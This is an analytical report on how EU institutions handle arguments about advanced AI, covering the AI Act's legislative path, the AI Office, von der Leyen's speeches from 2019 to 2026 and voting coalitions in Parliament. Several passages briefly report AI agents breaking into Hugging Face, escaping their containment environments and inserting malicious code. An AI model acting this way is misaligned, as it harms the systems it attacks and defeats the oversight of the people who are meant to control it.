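# How EU institutions shape which arguments about advanced AI are heard

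## How EU law on AI is made and what it means for an argument to be heard

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, a law in force since 1 August 2024. Three institutions share the work of making such laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, whose 720 members voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 national governments meet, each amend the proposal and have to agree on a single text before it becomes law. The Commission and national authorities then enforce it. (The European Council, despite its name, is a separate body: the summit of national leaders, which sets broad priorities and passes no laws.)

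Companies, campaigners, researchers and governments all bring EU institutions arguments about advanced AI, often called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that developers build on them. Their success depends a good deal on which institution they approach. One committee may ignore an argument that another body writes into law. This is partly because different people draft the text at each step, and fewer outsiders can change a proposal as it advances.

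### From proposal to law

Most EU laws, including the AI Act, pass through the ordinary legislative procedure, which begins with a proposal from the Commission. The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing laws, known as its right of initiative. Parliament, the Council and citizens can ask for a proposal, but as the Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the Commission decides whether to act and must give its reasons. It can also withdraw a proposal, as it did in 2025 with a planned directive on AI liability. Some of the political cues come from national leaders, who in October 2020 asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI, among other things, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law centred on high-risk systems.

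Officials in the Commission's departments, called directorates-general, write the first draft. Each department has its own field. DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, drafted the AI Act and now includes the AI Office. It has to consult other departments with an interest in the subject, such as those for justice or industry, whose officials may want different things from the text. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, oversee the departments and adopt proposals jointly under a president, at present Ursula von der Leyen. Each commissioner has a private office, or cabinet, with a few personally chosen political advisers. The cabinets check drafts for political problems, negotiate whatever the departments could not settle and prepare the commissioners' decision. An advocate with a technical fix therefore has most reason to see the drafting officials, while one with a political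 objection may do better with a cabinet.

The proposal then goes to Parliament and the Council in parallel. Members of Parliament sit in political groups, which are alliances of national parties that usually vote together. Each group needs at least 23 members from seven countries. Most of the work on a text happens in the lead committee, which is responsible for the subject. Two committees can share this role, as those for the internal market and for civil liberties did on the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *Overview* of the procedure, the group that takes charge of the proposal appoints a rapporteur, who drafts the committee's report and later negotiates for Parliament. The other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who coordinate their groups' amendments and bargain over the wording. Other members can also table amendments, but these need the support of the negotiators or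 a majority of the committee. The full Parliament then votes, usually on the committee's report.

In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical points and leaves the sensitive ones to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. The government that holds the six-month rotating presidency drafts the compromises. To adopt a text, ministers normally need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population, so four governments can block it if they represent more than 35% of the population. The Council often agrees its position early, in a "general approach". According to European Sources Online, it did so for the AI Act on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Between those two dates, general-purpose models became a main subject of the debate.

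Parliament's team, the Council presidency and the Commission try to reconcile the two positions in closed negotiations called trilogues. They work from a table with columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the compromise. An idea absent from the first three columns can still enter the fourth, but a negotiator has to use bargaining power to get it there.

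A trilogue deal binds nobody until Parliament and the Council approve it, but they nearly always do. According to the European Parliament's figures, the institutions agreed every file under the ordinary legislative procedure in the 2019–2024 term at first reading or early in the second, so none reached conciliation, the third and last stage. The voting rules give them a reason to finish early. At first reading, Parliament needs only a majority of the votes cast. At second reading, it needs 361 of its 720 members to amend or reject the Council's text, so an absent member in effect helps the Council. Each institution also has only three months to act at that stage, or four with an extension. Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

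Drafting continues after the Act is published. The European Commission notes in its answers to common questions that it can amend some parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for the most capable models. It also writes guidelines on what the legal terms mean. Standards bodies write technical standards, and outside experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council can also amend the Act, as they did with the AI omnibus, which changed and delayed parts of it. The omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the Act took more than three years. So an argument rejected in a trilogue may be considered again, though often by different people.

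### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. The European Commission now lists nine banned practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or works as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. Their providers will have to assess risks, log activity, document the system and allow for human oversight. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. A lower tier requires only disclosure. Chatbots must be identified as machines, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which the Commission expected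 to make up about 85% of all AI systems when it prepared the proposal.

Much of the AI Act comes from product-safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements before selling it. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) write in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that Parliament added a fundamental-rights agenda to that framework despite pressure from the Commission. Their source is a podcast, so the claim is only as reliable as an insider's account. It probably also overstates the difference between the two institutions, since the Commission's 2021 proposal already banned some uses of AI, including social scoring by public authorities.

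The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It treats a model as a component, which becomes a system once someone adds further parts such as a user interface. A general-purpose model, in the definition artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *Article 51*, "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Providers of these models must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, with somewhat lighter requirements for open-source models.

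Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer), which the European Commission estimates would cost tens of millions. The Commission can also designate other models, and may take into account how autonomously a model works and which tools it can use. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and keep the model secure. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, considers the threshold too high and objects to the exceptions for open-source models and military systems. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that open-source models with systemic risk still face the additional duties, so the open-source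 exception is narrower than that criticism suggests.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission official said the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The think tank Pour Demain, whose findings appear in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose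 models alone.

Outsiders also have formal ways to take part in this stage. A scientific panel of independent experts supports enforcement, a board of member states' representatives advises the Commission, and companies and civil society both sit on an advisory forum. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair for civil society (the deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group) and one for companies (an executive of a Portuguese analytics company).

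### The five stages of a hearing

Students of public policy often describe lawmaking as a cycle, which Arda divides into agenda-setting, formulation, decision, implementation and evaluation. The cycle tracks a law. An argument can drop out of it at any point while the law itself goes forward, so an argument needs a scale of its own. Its hearing is how far it gets along these five stages:

1. A meeting: a person with some part in the decision listens to the case.
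2. A public mention: such a person repeats it openly, for instance in a speech or in an own-initiative report, a non-binding parliamentary text that no Commission proposal prompted.
3. An amendment or proposal: somebody with the right to do so turns it into draft legal wording.
4. Adopted text: the wording survives the trilogue and the final votes. It matters where. Articles bind, while recitals, the numbered explanations that precede them, only guide their interpretation.
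5. Enforcement: an authority acts on the text by asking questions, opening an investigation, ordering a change or imposing a fine.

In a hypothetical case, a small research charity wants developers to report within 24 hours whenever a model gets out of its test environment. An adviser in a commissioner's cabinet meets the charity for an hour, and a month later the commissioner mentions "near misses" in a speech. The Commission's proposal contains nothing about such reporting, but a shadow rapporteur tables an amendment to require it, and Parliament includes the amendment in its position. In the trilogue, the presidency has no mandate to accept new reporting duties, and the rapporteur gives up the article in exchange for something her own group wants more. The final law keeps a recital encouraging developers to share lessons from testing. The charity can truthfully tell its donors that the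 law mentions its idea, but it contains no reporting duty for the AI Office to enforce.

The stages also apply to groups that want fewer rules. A trade association that opposes a duty succeeds when a member of the European Parliament tables an amendment to delete it and the deletion survives. It succeeds most when the Commission never drafts the duty, but that success is the hardest to observe.

Not every argument begins at the first stage. Shortly before the AI Office gained its powers, SaferAI and other groups wrote to von der Leyen and to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, urging them to use these powers firmly. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that they wanted the message on record "before the first decisions". They were trying to influence how an existing law would be enforced. Enforcement may also draw on a related law. When the AI Act's ban on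 "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Reaching a late stage of lawmaking is weaker evidence of an argument's influence than it seems. If a lobby asks for a clause and the clause then appears in the text, officials may have wanted it all along, or several governments may have asked for the same thing. Records of meetings and drafts often exist, but researchers usually have to learn the reasons for a choice from the people who made it.

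### The families of argument

Researchers tend to classify AI risks by the kind of harm or by its cause. For advocacy, it is more useful to group arguments by their leading reason and the action their advocates request, which gives seven main families.

| Family | The argument | What it asks lawmakers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | AI can discriminate, enable surveillance and violate privacy or dignity. | Ban some uses; require safeguards and remedies for others. |
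| Product safety | AI in a machine or medical device can injure people, as any faulty product can. | Set technical requirements and have makers check them before sale. |
| Loss of control and catastrophe | Very capable models may escape human direction or help somebody cause mass harm. | Make developers test for severe risks, and let regulators restrict a dangerous model. |
| Cybersecurity | Advanced models can help attackers break into computer systems, and attackers can target the models themselves. | Impose security duties, fund independent testing and give defenders access to strong models. |
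| Liability | People whom AI harms may struggle to prove who was at fault. | Ease the burden of proof, or make companies pay regardless of fault. |
| Competitiveness | Costly or unclear rules hold back European firms. | Simplify, delay or remove duties, and support the adoption of AI. |
| Technological sovereignty | Europe depends on foreign models, chips and computing power. | Invest in European alternatives and favour them in public purchasing. |

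One law can draw on several families of argument at once. In the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the ban on nudification by appealing to the dignity of women and children, and a request for new technical standards by appealing to competitiveness.

One event can also support several families of arguments. In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Experts told Soares that the incident illustrated both the loss of control over advanced AI and the use of models for cyberattacks. The European Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI, from the same month, includes more EU capacity to evaluate models before they enter the market, which the Commission expects to be operating by 2027. People who worry mainly about loss of control also want such evaluations,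 so a plan based on cybersecurity could give them much of what they ask for even if no one in the Commission has accepted their wider argument.

The pace of AI progress can be used to support opposite requests. On 30 November 2026 von der Leyen received a draft strategy for industrial AI from her special envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *Κομισιόν* (2026), reports that he presented it months ahead of schedule because the technology was advancing so fast, and that the draft warns that Europe will fall further behind unless it acts immediately. Von der Leyen concluded that hospitals, factories and farms should adopt AI sooner. Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident.

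## How the Commission sets its AI priorities and why they shifted

Ten weeks before Snabe gave her his draft strategy, von der Leyen had told the European Parliament that development of the most capable AI models should slow down. The two messages contradict each other less than they seem to, and both matter because, as president, she sets the Commission's programme. An argument she takes up is much more likely to become a proposal than one taken up by an ordinary member of Parliament. But it still has to pass through the Commission's own procedures, and much of what a president says in speeches never becomes a proposal.

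### From a promise to a draft law

A Commission president's priorities start with her political guidelines, a five-year programme that she presents to Parliament before it votes on her appointment. The European Council nominates the candidate, who then needs the votes of a majority of all members of Parliament. This gives the political groups some leverage, because a candidate who is unsure of a majority loses little by promising something a hesitant group wants. In 2019 von der Leyen, who had not been any group's lead candidate in the election, had two weeks between her nomination and the vote, and she won with nine votes more than she needed.

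Once elected by Parliament, the Commission president sends each future commissioner a mission letter that lists tasks and sometimes sets deadlines. In 2019 von der Leyen asked Margrethe Vestager, the incoming commissioner for digital policy, to coordinate a European approach to AI within a hundred days. In 2024 she gave Henna Virkkunen a portfolio for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy" and told her to open supercomputers to AI start-ups and prepare a law on cloud computing and AI. The 2024 letters also told every commissioner to help cut companies' reporting duties by at least a quarter and to hold regular talks with people affected by existing rules, which gave trade associations a place to take complaints about paperwork.

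The guidelines and letters cover five years, but the Commission chooses its proposals each year. According to *The 2026 State of the Union address* (Baraník, 2026), Parliament's committees discuss the next programme with the Commission in the first half of the year, and Parliament may adopt a resolution with its requests in July. In September the president gives her State of the Union speech and sends Parliament and the Council a letter of intent, which lists the most important initiatives for the coming year and any proposals she means to withdraw. The Commission presents its work programme in October. It has promised to take "due account" of the other two institutions' requests, which leaves it free to refuse them. There is no speech in election years, such as 2019 and 2024, because a new Commission is still forming.

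Officials then prepare the proposal. For the AI Act, they began with a white paper, a discussion document on which anyone could comment. It drew 1,215 responses, including 352 from companies and business associations, 406 from individuals and 160 from civil-society groups and trade unions. Next they wrote an impact assessment, in which they had to define the problem, compare ways of dealing with it and estimate the costs and benefits. They considered a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, binding rules for all AI and binding rules for high-risk systems only. They preferred the last option, with voluntary codes for everything else.

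The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and outside experts, checks the quality of impact assessments, and a proposal normally needs the board's approval. The board rejected the assessment for the AI Act in December 2020 and accepted a revised version in March 2021, a month before the Commission published the proposal. The other departments also give formal opinions on the draft, and an objection from one can delay it.

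Outsiders can influence most of these steps, but they need different material for each.

| Step | What an outsider can do | What helps the case |
|---|---|---|
| Political guidelines | Persuade the candidate's staff, or a group whose votes she needs | A short promise that wins support |
| Mission letters | Brief the members who question a nominee at the hearing | A task that clearly belongs to one commissioner |
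| Work programme | Get a request into the committees' talks or the July resolution; see the cabinets before September | Urgency, and backing from governments or political groups |
| Public consultation | Answer the questions and attach studies | Evidence of who has the problem and how serious it is |
| Impact assessment | Supply data and a fully worked-out option | Estimates of costs and benefits |
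| Scrutiny board | Very little, as the board reviews the officials' work | Sound methods in the studies the officials cite |
| Consultation between departments | Brief a department that is likely to object | A legal conflict, or harm to that department's field |

The technical steps probably favour arguments that can be backed with numbers. The officials behind the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. A company can confirm or dispute such a figure from its own accounts. Nobody has comparable data on how likely a future model is to escape human control, so people who worry about that have to rely on expert judgement, laboratory tests and a small number of real incidents. Rights groups have a similar difficulty, because a price for lost dignity means very little. Officials can describe such harms in words, but numbers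 are easier to defend before a board that checks methods. Warnings of catastrophe therefore probably do better in guidelines and speeches than in an impact assessment.

The Commission can also skip the assessment when it considers a matter urgent, as it did with the AI omnibus. So a proposal with enough political support faces a lower standard of evidence, which helps whichever argument the president currently favours.

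### The power to withdraw

The Commission can also end a legislative procedure it has started. The EU treaties let it change a proposal until the Council acts, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that it may withdraw one as well. In that case, the Commission had withdrawn a proposal on loans to countries outside the EU because Parliament and the Council wanted to keep decisions that the Commission had meant to take, and the Council sued. The Court sided with the Commission but required it to give the other two institutions its reasons, and barred it from using withdrawal to veto amendments merely because it dislikes them. It can withdraw a proposal if the amendments would defeat the proposal's purpose.

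This makes it easier to stop a law than to pass one. A campaigner who wants a new rule has to win over the Commission, Parliament and the Council, while one who wants a pending proposal withdrawn may need to persuade only the Commission, particularly if talks have stalled. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of an agreement. Parliament can protest against such a decision or challenge it in court, but it cannot write a replacement proposal itself.

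The power ends when a law is adopted. By the time von der Leyen's Commission came to see parts of the AI Act as a burden, the Act was already in force, so it had to propose an amending law and find majorities for it. Opponents of a rule therefore do best to act before it is adopted.

### From ethics to extinction, 2019 to 2023

Von der Leyen made her first and most exact commitment on AI in her political guidelines of July 2019, where she promised legislation on its "human and ethical implications" within her first hundred days in office. Her Commission published the white paper on day 81, but that was a discussion document, and the proposal for a law came fourteen months later. In her State of the Union speech of September 2020, which was mostly about the pandemic and the recovery from it, she repeated the promise with a more realistic date and said that algorithms must not be a black box.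 The reasons she gave in these years were fundamental-rights arguments.

Three years later, on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen took up a very different argument. She read out in Parliament a single-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, had published it that May. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers. Von der Leyen used the statement to argue for the AI Act, for an international scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change, and for giving European start-ups access to supercomputers.

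On the five-stage scale, extinction risk had reached a public mention by one of the EU's most prominent speakers. But she attached no new binding rule to it. The AI Act was already in trilogue, and start-ups wanted supercomputers regardless of extinction risk. The warning also had little effect on how people later remembered the speech. Baraník's summary three years later mentions global governance, responsible innovation and the AI Act, but not extinction.

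He does mention her announcement, in the same speech, that she had asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, to write a report on Europe's competitiveness. That request probably had more effect than the extinction warning on what the Commission later proposed.

### Competitiveness first, 2024 and 2025

Draghi published his report in September 2024. He wrote that American developers had built about 70% of the most important AI models since 2017, that few European companies used AI, and that overlapping rules, including the AI Act and data-protection law, held back those that tried to. He recommended simpler rules, more computing power and a plan to bring AI into strategic sectors such as health, farming, advanced manufacturing and defence. He estimated that Europe needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year across the whole economy.

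The Commission's turn towards competitiveness began before Draghi finished his report. Von der Leyen, who had chosen the report's subject herself, presented the guidelines for her second term in July 2024, two months before it was published. As Baraník sets out, competitiveness was already the first of the guidelines' seven priorities, and it included simpler rules for business and faster adoption of digital technology. Draghi supported the change with figures, a list of sectors and his own reputation.

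In January 2025 the Commission turned many of Draghi's recommendations into a programme, the Competitiveness Compass. By September 2026 it had adopted 54 of the programme's 65 initiatives, according to its letter of intent that month. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen credited the "logic of the Draghi and Letta reports" and said that twelve omnibus proposals would save about €17 billion a year in administrative costs. Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, had written about the single market. In September 2025 Draghi also called for a pause in the high-risk part of the AI Act, and two months later the Commission proposed a delay. Many companies had asked for the same thing, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much his call mattered.

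In these years von der Leyen believed that AI was advancing quickly. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, she said the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, and she used that expectation to argue for investment. The same expectation could also support the conclusion that developers need stricter supervision, which she had more or less reached in September 2023.

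By Ursula von der Leyen's *2025 State of the Union Address*, which she opened with the words "Europe is in a fight", independence had become the main theme. She said a European AI was "essential" to Europe's future independence. She told Parliament that others had used Europe's dependencies against it, and that the EU would therefore invest heavily in digital and clean technology (Science Business, *Europe's independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*, 2025). She promised large investments in AI gigafactories, very large computing centres where European companies could train their own models, and mentioned a declaration on AI and technology by European companies. Unlike competitiveness, technological sovereignty can justify spending public money on a European product that costs more than an American one, but she used both arguments to support much the same projects.

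### The speech of 16 September 2026

A year later, in her 2026 speech, von der Leyen returned to the risks of AI and spent longer on them than she had in 2023. She named AI and climate change as the two issues that would decide Europe's future prosperity and security. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) covers her warnings in detail. She first warned that models in development would make hacking attacks possible on a scale nobody had expected, and that Europe's adversaries would soon have those models. She then turned to systems that can help build more capable versions of themselves. She said that AI agents had already escaped from the environments meant to contain them or had inserted malicious code, and that developers had been raising the alarm since the Hugging Face incident in July.

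The Commission president took the idea of a slowdown from the industry. The chief executives of the most advanced companies were saying that it was time to slow down on "self-recursive models" and to "pace the frontier", and she saw no reason for governments to be less clear than the people who build the technology. A Reuters report, published by Business Standard as *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), described her position as support for "a pause". Her own words were weaker, because pacing means continuing development at a lower speed, and she left the companies to decide that speed.

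Most of the AI passage, though, concerned putting the technology to use. Europe could gain more than anyone else from AI without inventing it, she argued, much as countries across Western Europe mastered the printing press after a German had invented it. The official summary, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists three AI initiatives:

- a meeting with the main frontier labs on how Europe can support their efforts to pace the frontier;
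- continued work with partner countries on evaluating and verifying models and on early warning;
- initiatives for industrial AI, due in November, in health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

Several of these sectors also appear in Draghi's report. The simplification agenda continued. In the letter of intent she signed on the day of the speech, von der Leyen described progress in AI as a "tipping point" and promised to apply "simplicity by design" to all new proposals.

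*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) collects reactions to the speech. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on severe AI risks, called von der Leyen unusually direct. But he found no red lines, no independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and no answer to what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, a critic of the big technology companies, disliked hearing the words of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, copied "almost wholesale". Uuk wanted the Commission to go further in the same direction, while Crider objected that an American company had set that direction.

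### Dublin, the blueprint and the missing meeting

It is unclear whether the meeting with the labs has taken place. Press reports on the two main AI events of the following months, in Dublin and Brussels, do not mention it. Work on the parts of the speech about AI adoption progressed faster.

On 13 November the 27 national leaders held what The Brussels Times describes as their first in-depth discussion of AI, at an informal summit in Dublin. Their guests were Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI developer Mistral. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026) describes the subject as a balance between building an industry and developing the technology responsibly, and the choice of guests fits that description. Von der Leyen's account afterwards was mostly about industry and money. She said 37% of EU businesses had used AI in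 2025, compared with 66% in Finland. The Commission was mobilising about €30 billion for seven gigafactories, and she put the investment needed for technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, with a proposal on financing to follow. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027.

Joining the leaders at the Dublin summit was a rare opportunity for Hinton and Mensch, but it is hard to say what either achieved. An informal summit adopts no law, and the plans von der Leyen described had been under way for months. In her September speech, she had already promised industrial initiatives for November, so the date of the next step did not depend on anything the leaders heard in Dublin.

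That next step was Snabe's blueprint, which he presented with her in Brussels on 30 November. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak reports that it contains ten initiatives for the Commission and industry, with goals for 2030 and measures for the next twelve months. Snabe's aims for Europe include 15% of the world's computing capacity, a stronger position in advanced chips, and AI tools for preventive health care and precision agriculture. These are recommendations, and the Commission would have to propose any legislation they require and put it through the procedures described above.

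Von der Leyen's remarks on that occasion are in tension with her statement in September that Europe did not need to "develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. She now said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here". She warned that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others".

The difference is partly one of emphasis. In September she had also said that Europe needed more computing power and its own AI capabilities, above all for national security. In November she still spent most of her time on hospitals, factories and farms. One can consistently hold that the American leaders should slow down on self-improving systems while Europe catches up on ordinary ones. A slowdown there would even make catching up easier, although she has not made that argument in public.

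Her arguments are still in tension. In September she stressed that anyone can get the greatest value from AI without building the best models, which would mean that being behind on those models is no great problem for Europe. In November she stressed that others can cut off access to them, which would make it a serious one. The practical consequences of the two views differ by many billions of euros. She has also not explained whether a European developer that reached the frontier would have to pace itself too.

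### Incidents, company warnings or dependence?

She may have started discussing risk in her speeches again because of the summer's incidents, warnings from company chiefs, or worry about dependence on foreign technology. The dates help to distinguish between these explanations.

Concern about dependence on American models came first. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for all users after President Trump ordered it to block foreign nationals, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Five days later, at a G7 lunch in France with Trump and several heads of AI companies, von der Leyen asked for European access to the best models. She spoke of "complementary strengths", with American companies building frontier models and Europe becoming a leading market for industrial AI. The September line about not needing to develop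 the frontier technology therefore repeated a position from June. That position had supported her request for access, because a customer is easier to trust with a powerful model than a rival is.

At the same lunch, a month before the July break-in at Hugging Face, she also called for independent bodies to evaluate AI models before release, telling the other leaders that aircraft undergo tests before they fly, as the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) reports. This makes it less likely that the break-in changed her mind about safety. She may have wanted testing partly because of earlier worries about hacking, since Anthropic had developed one of the blocked models to find flaws in computer code, and security experts thought it could make attacks on banks much more powerful. Testing may also have been a condition for getting access at all. The break-in gave her an example to cite in September, when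 she added escaped agents and self-improvement to the dangers she named.

The timing and wording of the call to slow down, which June does not explain, both point to the companies. On 12 September Amodei published his appeal to pace the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. Four days later von der Leyen used his phrase, credited the idea to chief executives and offered to support what they were doing. The rest of the passage was probably older. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, attended the speech at her invitation, and she announced an alliance with Canada on AI, which takes more than four days to arrange. A few sentences on pacing could easily have been added at the end.

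Warnings from company chiefs are not enough on their own to change the Commission's priorities. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement in 2023, and von der Leyen quoted it, but she then focused on competitiveness for two years. By September 2026 she could point to a recent incident and a recent loss of access to American models. The request had also become easier to grant. The companies were offering to slow themselves down, and nearly all the leading ones are American, so she could agree without asking anything of a European firm or the member states.

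Dependence seems to have put advanced models high on her agenda by June, and it explains the November speech better than either of the other two factors. The company chiefs most likely supplied the remedy she endorsed in September. The incidents made both easier to defend, but it is hard to find a policy she adopted only because of them. Early drafts of the speech or its writers' recollections could overturn this reading.

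### A change in speeches or in law?

The Commission's official summary of the September speech lists three AI initiatives: a meeting, continued work with partner countries, and a set of plans for industry. None is a proposal for a law. Soares and Jahangir report that in the same speech von der Leyen announced an EU Kids Act, with details to come the next day, that would restrict children's use of social media and is likely to cover AI chatbots. On the scale of hearings, child safety was moving towards a proposal, while the slowdown was still a public mention.

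Arguments from competitiveness and sovereignty had already produced the omnibus proposals and the planned Cloud and AI Development Act, through which the Commission wants to triple the EU's computing capacity and increase demand for European cloud services. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that it was ironic to praise guardrails after working with the technology industry to weaken Europe's digital rules. He has a point about the order of events, because the AI omnibus had entered into force less than two months before the speech.

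His criticism applies less well to the most capable models. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk were already law, and the AI Office's new enforcement powers go well beyond inviting a provider to a discussion, so von der Leyen did not necessarily need a new proposal to act on what she said. She could have promised the AI Office more staff or said what it should do about a model that helps to build its successor, but the official list of initiatives contains neither. The speech did not prompt the Office's first formal requests to providers, which went out more than three weeks earlier.

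## How political groups in the Parliament sort arguments about AI

Five weeks after von der Leyen called for a slowdown, members of the European Parliament debated the global governance of AI. A Commission president can choose a position and speak for her institution, but nobody can do that in the Parliament, where more than 200 national parties hold seats (Jacques Delors Institute, 2026). Most of these parties belong to one of eight political groups, and an argument about AI needs support from enough groups to form a majority. In practice, it nearly always needs support from the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes von der Leyen's party.

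### Which coalitions have a majority

Group sizes change a little whenever a member leaves or switches groups. The 2026 figures below come from HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles official voting data. Its page *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records the final vote on the AI omnibus on 16 June, and the figures include absent members. The 2024 figures are the European Parliament's own, from the first session after the election.

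| Group | Politics | July 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre right | 188 | 184 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Centre left | 136 | 136 |
| Patriots for Europe (PfE) | Hard right | 84 | 85 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | National conservatives | 78 | 81 |
| Renew Europe | Liberals | 77 | 77 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Greens and regionalists | 53 | 53 |
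| The Left | Left | 46 | 45 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | Far right | 25 | 27 |
| Non-attached members | No group | 33 | 30 |
| Total | | 720 | 718 |

With every seat filled, a majority of all members is 361. Two coalitions reach it comfortably enough to matter, and both contain the EPP.

| Coalition | Seats | Distance from 361 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP, S&D, Renew (the centre) | 397 | 36 above |
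| EPP, ECR, PfE, ESN (the right) | 377 | 16 above |
| EPP, ECR, PfE | 350 | 11 below |
| EPP, S&D | 320 | 41 below |
| S&D, Renew, Greens, The Left | 311 | 50 below |
| ECR, PfE, ESN | 193 | 168 below |

The four groups to the EPP's left could not reach 361 votes even with every non-attached member. Adding ECR instead would bring them to 392 on paper, but The Left would then have to agree on a text with national conservatives. The other groups can therefore rarely win without the EPP, while the EPP can choose between partners. S&D and Renew know this, so the EPP probably has more bargaining power than its quarter of the seats would give it.

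On 26 March 2026 the EPP voted with the right on migration and, within half an hour, with the centre on AI. It first joined ECR, the Patriots and ESN in voting to open negotiations on tougher rules for returning migrants who have no right to stay. That passed by 389 votes to 206, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026). The Jacques Delors Institute calls a coalition of these four groups atypical of the Parliament's earlier politics. In the vote on Parliament's position on the AI omnibus that followed, ECR and the Patriots had tabled a long list of amendments. None got more than 220 votes in the recorded votes, according to the European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026), so most of the EPP must have voted against them.

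Few votes require 361 members in favour. Abstentions do not count at first reading or for most non-binding resolutions. On 16 June, 423 members voted for the AI omnibus, 57 voted against and 174 abstained, so a majority of the 480 votes cast was 241. On 26 March, members adopted an amendment to a law on detecting child abuse material online by a single vote, 307 to 306.

An amendment at second reading needs 361 votes, which can be hard to find. On 16 June, 365 members of the three centre groups voted, and 338 of them supported the omnibus, 23 short of 361. The other 85 votes in favour came mainly from the Greens, the Patriots and ECR. The four groups of the right-hand coalition had 342 members voting, too few to pass an amendment at second reading even if all of them had agreed. An advocate who wants the Parliament to add something to a law therefore has much better odds at first reading.

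### How a group reaches its line

A handful of people usually decide what a group of 80 or 180 members will do on any one law. The group's coordinator in each committee assigns files to its members and bargains with the other groups' coordinators over who becomes rapporteur. On technical subjects, the other members tend to follow the advice of the group's rapporteur or shadow rapporteur. The group's staff advisers often know the subject better than most of its members. They draft amendments, read those of the other groups and recommend how to vote.

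Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian Socialist, followed the AI omnibus for S&D in the civil-liberties committee. According to Fakti.bg, he told the plenary that thanks to his group the law banned systems that make intimate images without consent, kept companies' duty to train their staff, and left the rules on transparency and oversight intact. Members of other groups wanted some of the same things, so his account is better evidence of what S&D cared about than of what it achieved alone.

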